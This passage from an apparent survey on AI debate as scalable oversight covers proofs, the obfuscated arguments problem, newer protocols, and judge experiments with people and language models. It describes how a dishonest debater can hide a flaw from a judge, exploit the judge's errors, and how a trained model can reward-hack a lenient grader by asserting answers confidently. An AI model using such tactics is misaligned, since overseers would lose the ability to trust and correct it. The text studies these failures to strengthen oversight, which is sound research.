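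The judge sees only one line of argument but can learn about the rest from it, because an opponent who wanted to win chose it as the weakest. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

A longer version of the bottle problem shows the procedure. A depot makes eight deliveries of different sizes, with 36 bottles in every crate. The proposer says the total is 7,072 bottles. The correct total is 7,092, and the proposer's mistake is in the third delivery, where it has again multiplied 24 by 36 and got 844. In each round the proposer splits the disputed total into two halves, and the critic says which half is wrong.

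| Round | Total in dispute | Proposer's two halves | Half the critic disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deliveries 1–8: 7,072 | 3,328 + 3,744 | Deliveries 1–4: 3,328 |
| 2 | Deliveries 1–4: 3,328 | 1,836 + 1,492 | Deliveries 3–4: 1,492 |
| 3 | Deliveries 3–4: 1,492 | 844 + 648 | Delivery 3: 844 |

If a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is also wrong, so the proposer can't hide the error. The judge checks one addition per round and then a single multiplication, 24 × 36. Each extra round doubles the number of deliveries the debate can cover, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 deliveries and twenty for about a million.

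Outside arithmetic, the argument is less secure. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may reject a true premise that both debaters accept, so the honest debater's argument fails at a point nobody thought to defend. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are also hard to defend, since any single piece is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

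Debaters' stated confidence needs careful scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. In *Debate update*, a 2020 follow-up to the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge who just picks the better prediction will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They instead use a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so it lowers the dishonest debater's average score.

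### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm. They prove that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if the debaters play optimally.

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these questions, such as who wins a game of limited length under perfect play, may need exponentially many steps. Debaters play optimally if each always makes the statement that does best against every possible reply.

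The proof builds up one statement at a time. Let H be the judge and q the question. A judge working alone computes H(q), which covers the questions that are easy to answer. If one debater, Alice, can offer evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept, which covers questions whose answers are easy to check (the class NP). If Bob can then reply with y, the answer is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

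In words, Alice has a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. More turns add more alternations:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Every PSPACE question can take this form with a polynomial number of turns, by a standard theorem of complexity theory. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

In a debate over how many primes there are below 2³⁰⁰, the halving procedure takes 300 rounds, after which the judge tests one number for primality. But the debaters need exact counts for enormous ranges, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about people or language models.

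Halving also fails when a process involves chance. In a dispute over a weather simulation, for example, Alice could choose the random disturbances so that each step looked plausible and none was wrong, but the overall outcome was extremely unlikely.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic of the bottle total could identify the wrong half by adding up the deliveries. Sometimes, though, a critic knows that a conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Researchers had raised it as a theoretical possibility years before Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters could readily exploit it.

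Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take them far too long. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some X and none above X. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting claims this way, the judge will almost certainly end up checking a range that contains no factor and won't detect the lie.

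A judge can't reliably catch a flawed argument just by being more suspicious. If one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody knows which, checking 100 at random misses it 90% of the time. When that happens, the judge can't tell the argument from a correct one whose opponent keeps insisting that it contains a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime example would fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. Their physics debates were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater supports the answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two incomplete ones already had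 over 20 claims each, and in one of them the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

An expert may be right for reasons that no layperson could follow, such as long experience with similar problems. To persuade the judge, the expert must build a different, much longer argument, and may be no better than anyone else at finding mistakes in such an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find the flaws. This means the argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many of its steps fail. Later protocols have developed both possibilities.

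### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the proposer to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. The critic reads the argument and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For instance, if the proposer drafts a legal contract, it also has to justify every passage, but the human reads only the passage in dispute.

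Obfuscation fails here because the critic has enough computing power to check everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win using computation polynomial in the length of the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets.

They extend the result to judgements on which people disagree. For example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, the proposer predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw. If the critic objects, a group of raters looks at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. To handle simulations that involve chance, the debaters jointly generate the random numbers that decide each uncertain step, so neither can choose a convenient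 outcome.

The extension works only if the final answer isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. If changing the probability of each judgement by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most K × ε, the number of human judgements grows with K². For an argument of 10,000 steps, this saves effort only if K is well below 100. A fixed number of judgements can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times. The proof establishes how the number of judgements grows, but a practical version would need far fewer.

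Two assumptions limit the method more fundamentally. The first is that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. The second is that there is a complete argument, rather than just an expert's intuition, that humans could check and that is short enough to write down.

The judge's share of the work can be remarkably small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to decide a question correctly. Suppose the proposer writes out a calculation of s elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The critic's pointer to a faulty operation takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads the pointer, the operation's two inputs and its claimed result, so

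bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a million operations that is about 23 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information allowed for each question length.

These debaters are again all-powerful, so the result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since a judge may need a lot of background to understand even one disputed step. But the result shows that the amount a judge has to read isn't the main obstacle if the critic can find the flaw.

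### Giving each claim a probability

A critic who can't find the flaw may still know how likely each claim is to be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a protocol around this:

1. The proposer, or prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims.
2. The critic, or estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
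3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

The prover earns points for spotting errors in the estimates, and the points grow with each round.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the conclusion, because one of the ten must be false. To score, the prover has to find a badly wrong probability. It will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The dishonest prover now gains almost nothing when nobody can find the flaw.

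The drawback is that the estimator can give the same probabilities for an honest prover with ten true subclaims, all of them necessary, as for a dishonest one, so the protocol rejects both. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

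A claim might count as true if most of 99 papers support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that an overseer should distrust arguments like the second one anyway when they rest on imprecise human judgements.

They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, as long as it can answer all the subclaims itself. An honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from winning, even if the argument is unstable. An unstable argument can therefore keep the overseer from getting a correct answer, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover.

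The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so individual lies can still succeed. The prover also has to settle on a strategy first, because the estimator's winning strategy depends on it. In the proof, the estimator uses computation "comparable" to the prover's, but the amount includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

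### Checking a random claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the first two gaps with a simpler protocol. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, meaning that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument. The proposer then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a human can judge.

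If the conclusion is false despite 66 supporting papers out of 99, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. A critic who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and find a mistake about a quarter of the time. In general, the chance of following a lie down through d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a single debate catches a wrong answer at least one time in 64, and 191 debates catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

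The guarantee applies to each question separately, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on the same argument, because the number of verdicts must grow in proportion to ρᵈ.

When every step in a long chain of reasoning has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps. This lower bound then means that random checking saves no work over checking every step. The bottle calculation is such a chain, but debate works there because the critic can redo the arithmetic and find the mistake. When the critic can't find the mistake, none of these protocols can check the chain with a practical amount of work.

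An overseer who relies on random checking may not need an opponent, since a program could do the sampling. Li and colleagues discuss a July 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses only one prover. It works when the conclusion still holds if a small share of the judgements are wrong, or when the judgements follow a particular algebraic pattern.

Repeating debates gives a fallible judge more chances to reject a correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the proof for doubly-efficient debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct, and Li and colleagues treat them the same way. Suppose instead that the judge has an independent 1% chance of error in each debate, and that one loss is enough to reject an answer. An honest proposer would then lose at least one of the 191 debates 85% of the time. The risk is greater still if debaters learn to exploit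 the judge's systematic errors, which is known as judge hacking.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) object in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may learn other things from the debate. A debater who could win with several different true arguments can choose which to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use those choices to influence what else the judge comes to believe.

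## When a debate improves the judge's verdict

Experiments on debate have to use ordinary language models and people instead of the ideal debaters and judges in the proofs. In most experiments, researchers prompt existing models to debate, without training them to win, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

### Stories the judge could not read

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers to hard reading-comprehension questions in debates of one or two turns. Neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

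*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer exchanges on questions from the same dataset. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read a science-fiction story of about 6,300 tokens. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story, and the judge lost points for every extra round. Judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

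The judges' mistakes suggested that the debaters' skill was part of the reason. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Better debaters should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

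Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, confirmed this prediction with AI debaters. They made a model more persuasive by having it write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the side with the right answer gained more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate. With the most persuasive debaters, AI judges that couldn't see the story were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%.

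### When the judge can see everything

In all these experiments, the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps without that advantage. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

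On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat both consultancy and the judge working alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the article. Much of debate's benefit came from giving the judge some of the text.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

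A debate can therefore help a judge by giving it new information or by pointing out a mistake in what it already has. If the judge of the bottle problem can't see the depot's records, a debater who quotes the line "24 crates" gives it a fact it had no other way of getting. If the judge has the records and the full working, a debater can only point to the line where 24 × 36 was miscalculated as 844.

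Overseers face both situations. METR's investigators had more transcripts than they could read, so their position was closer to that of the judge with no access to the story. A reviewer who has read a whole software patch and still can't judge it needs the second kind of help, and the early experiments provide little evidence about that.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied the second situation with newer models. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and solution.

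They scored the judges by macro-F1. To calculate it, one first works out an F1 score for wrong solutions:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, b is the number of right solutions it rejects, and c is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. A second F1 score measures the same thing for right solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all 100 scores 0.95 on the right ones and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.

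Debate raised macro-F1 clearly in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% |
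| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 38% → 43% |

Elasky and colleagues report that in the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all solutions. The last column of the table shows the approximate false acceptance rate, calculated by dividing their counts by the number of wrong solutions. The comparison is rougher for the last pairing because the consultancy run covered more problems than the debate run. By this measure, debate cut false acceptances by a third to a half, without making the judges reject more right solutions. But the rates after debate are still high, and Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong grids even with a critic.

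Extra compute alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues gave judges a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. The second consultant made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to whether two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

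For the first condition, they compared the critic's verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher, based on their counts. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's input. In all five pairings, successful or not, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference alone doesn't make a model a useful critic.

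After a successful debate, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability, along with its weaknesses. The critics usually erred by endorsing wrong solutions and rarely invented objections to right ones. They also had no reason to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how well these judges would handle a critic that did.

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations for correct verdicts and note whether each judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, the judge had checked in 91–100% of debates. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but 16–31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges often summarised the arguments instead of testing them.

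One of the published debates shows how a critic can change the verdict. A program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, and it treated any total of at least n as possible for a tree of n nodes. Without a critic, the Qwen judge ran the sample inputs, found no fault and approved the program. With a critic, who pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, or 5 for three nodes, the judge derived this minimum itself, made up a test case that the program failed, and rejected the program.

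In the other debate, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Because five pairings are limited evidence, Elasky and colleagues call the first condition only a well-supported hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the results whether either is enough alone. The successful pairings used the most capable models, so general ability may explain both conditions. No human checked Claude's labels, although a fall from 67–82% to 16–31% is too large for a few bad labels to explain.

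### One objection did most of the work

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdicts after seeing only the solution and the critic's first statement matched those from the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one turn and three.

This seems to conflict with the theory, in which each extra round lets the judge settle a dispute over a much larger piece of work. The likely explanation is that these solutions were short, so a critic that had found a bug could immediately give a failing input for the judge to test. The halving procedure for the bottle deliveries becomes useful when no single statement is small enough for the judge to check. Debaters that haven't been trained to debate may also make poor use of extra rounds.

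The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge performs without a critic. Elasky and colleagues reran the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge and a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own test.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
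| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 points |

Debate scores about the same in every row, and the last gain could be due to chance. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the lone judge worse. Its instruction to construct a failing test seems to have encouraged some judges to invent one. In one case, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of an indexing bug that the code explicitly guards against. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so it isn't better in general.

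Mistakes in the answer key can distort results too. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, debate appeared to raise the judges' false acceptance rate from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task is to produce a series of dates that includes both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the tests pass only programs that return nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge rightly approved, and the benchmark counted the approval as a mistake.

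### People who start with the wrong belief

A human overseer usually has an opinion before the debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether a debate can change that opinion when it is wrong. The researchers picked ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three turns of at most 100 words.

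About half of the human judges held a true general belief about the subject and half a false one. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. This balance let the experiment measure both how often a debate corrects people and how often it misleads them, and it kept the results from depending on how many judges happened to know the subject. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

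The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The voting results reuse judgments from the debate conditions.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of several judges, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three increases after debate were statistically significant, and the small drop after consultancy wasn't. But the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would also have raised its accuracy, to about 50%. The final gap between debate and consultancy is about nine points, which could be due to chance with around 100 people in each group. The result is encouraging, but one experiment of this size isn't conclusive.

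Most of the improvement under voting also came from the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so weighting and counting their votes added about four points. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right more often, 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

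Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already studied prior beliefs on a subject where they are stronger, COVID-19. They had 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources debated each claim. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

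Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy came mainly from the mainstream group, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy, while the sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The sceptics started almost as accurate as the mainstream group because a general outlook predicts little about how someone judges claims as specific as whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The later study deliberately linked general beliefs to its specific statements, which may be why its judges started with lower accuracy and had more to correct.

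Debate helped judges who were already right keep their answer. In the mainstream group, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Across both groups, only about half of the judges who started out right kept their answer when a consultant argued against it.

In both studies, the researchers assigned the debaters their sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their prior beliefs. A model may therefore argue badly for a statement that it would itself label false, which makes the judge's job easier. An overseer is more likely to face a model whose wrong answer matches its beliefs, or one that has become good at deceiving. The statements on the ten subjects are a further limit, because the researchers wrote them without having outside experts verify them,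 and they test knowledge of facts more than reasoning.

### AI judges, alone and in panels

The same debates gave no consistent benefit to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance, and it did no better with debate than with consultancy. Three other commercial models barely changed, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

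All the commercial models were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, although the study's title could suggest that people make better judges. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little. To create judges that a debate could help, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief, which brought their accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o by 7 to 10 points and did little for the rest. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

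Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate. AI judges without such instructions were right 69.8% of the time, and human judges 70.1%.

Panels of AI judges showed the same conformity as models in iterative debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were given a true belief and others a false one. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time.

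Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges with different models and personas, but made no significant difference in panels of seven identical models. The experiment varied models and personas together, so either could be the cause. Going from three judges to seven didn't help in any format, as the evidence on shared errors would suggest.

### Looking for the crux together

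If a weak judge struggles to decide between two experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two models first answer a question independently. Each then reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, step or subquestion that the disagreement depends on. Each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then answers the question. In the bottle problem, the models should notice that they differ over 24 × 36 and recalculate it.

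The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, each of which exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. In this test's version of standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer to the end.

| What the judge had | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each model's separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

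Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and tests. Its average advantage was 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 was paired with Kimi K2 and 4.3 points when GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4. Weak judges benefited from disagreement resolution, while stronger judges did slightly better with a debate.

Since one of the two models was always right, a judge who picked between them at random would score 50%. The judge scored 49.2% with debate, so debate did not help it choose between the two answers. Debate raised the judge's score above 19.6% only by narrowing the options to two. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the methods.

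The new method is effectively an iterative debate between two models, and the judge hardly affects the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. The method works when the models settle on the better answer, which depends on the models used. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

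Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the models can still agree on a wrong answer. They assume the models are trying to be honest, and their test left out questions both models got wrong. As in other iterative debates, an overseer should save the models' first answers.

### Why the results differ

The studies' seemingly contradictory results on whether debate works are easier to reconcile when we compare what the debaters had that the judge lacked and what the judge could do without them.

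| Study and judge | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Sources and knowledge | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people | Knowledge | 41% | 49% | 58% |
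| The same study, Claude Sonnet 4 | Little | 85% | 77% | 79% |
| Jiang and colleagues, weak AI | Expert reasoning | 20% | 57% | 49% |

(Jiang and colleagues' consultancy figure is for two separate consultants. In the other rows, one consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The two studies of prior beliefs measured accuracy without help just before the debate, and the table gives the figure for the debate group.)

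Debate helped most when the debaters had facts that the judge lacked but could easily understand. This probably explains much of the difference between human and AI judges, since Claude already knew facts about supersonic airliners that the people didn't. Debate did little for judges who already knew the answer, and it didn't help judges choose between two arguments they couldn't understand.

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings could see the whole problem, but they too lacked something the critic could supply, in this case a counterexample they could verify. Hard science questions often have no such simple check. Judges with similar knowledge can still benefit differently from a debate, depending on how well they follow the arguments. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B both scored 22.8% on one set of graduate-level science questions without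 help. After reading debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 on those questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%.

Changing only the baseline can reverse a result. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for consultants who were right and consultants who were wrong, so we can estimate the results for a consultant that is usually right. For the debate column, we assume that accuracy is 70.1% whether the answer being checked is right or wrong.

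| | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 63% | 30% |
| Right answers rejected | 16% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 61% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the answers are right | 79% | 70% |

Debate wins the usual comparison, in which the consultant is wrong half the time. It loses on accuracy once the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and most models that people consult are. Yet the judges still distinguish right from wrong better after a debate. They are also readier to reject an answer, which costs a lot when most answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, they would catch about 70 errors instead of 37, but they would reject about 270 right answers instead of 145. (The estimate also assumes that the questions a model gets wrong are no harder to judge than the others, which is optimistic.)

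Kenton and colleagues saw the same trade-off when the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it argued without an opponent, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When it argued against an opponent, judges caught many more of its mistakes but accepted somewhat fewer of its right answers.

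Accepting every answer the model gives is an even harder baseline to beat. In the example with 100 errors, it would be more accurate than either consultancy or debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that every oversight method should be compared with this baseline. They gave people questions that GPT-4 had answered with 75% accuracy, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Some participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. This didn't make them more accurate overall, but it did make them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong.

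## Using debate to train models

In the experiments so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the model whose answer it judged. Irving and colleagues proposed using the verdict as a reward to train the model. Elasky and colleagues also had this use in mind, but they tested only the verdicts and trained no models. The judge's errors matter more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

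In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from another AI model's judgment of the answers. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of getting better at the task.

Suppose a model can answer problems like the bottle shipment in two styles. When it writes out every multiplication, it gets 60% of the problems right, and the judge accepts exactly those answers. When it skips the working and says that a standard calculation confirms the total, it gets 40% right, but the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The average reward is 0.6 for the careful style and 0.9 for the confident style. Training pushes the model towards the confident style, so its reward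 rises by half while its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

A critic can reverse this incentive without catching every error. If the critic exposes a share s of the wrong totals, and the judge treats the other answers as before, the confident style earns

0.9 × (1 − 0.6s)

This drops below 0.6 once s is above about 56%. From then on, careful work pays better.

### How a model finds the judge's mistakes

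Judges that grade answers for training err mostly by giving undeserved credit, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders. On science questions, one weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of the items it graded and wrongly refused 4.4%, when judged against a panel of leading models. The problem can get worse during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

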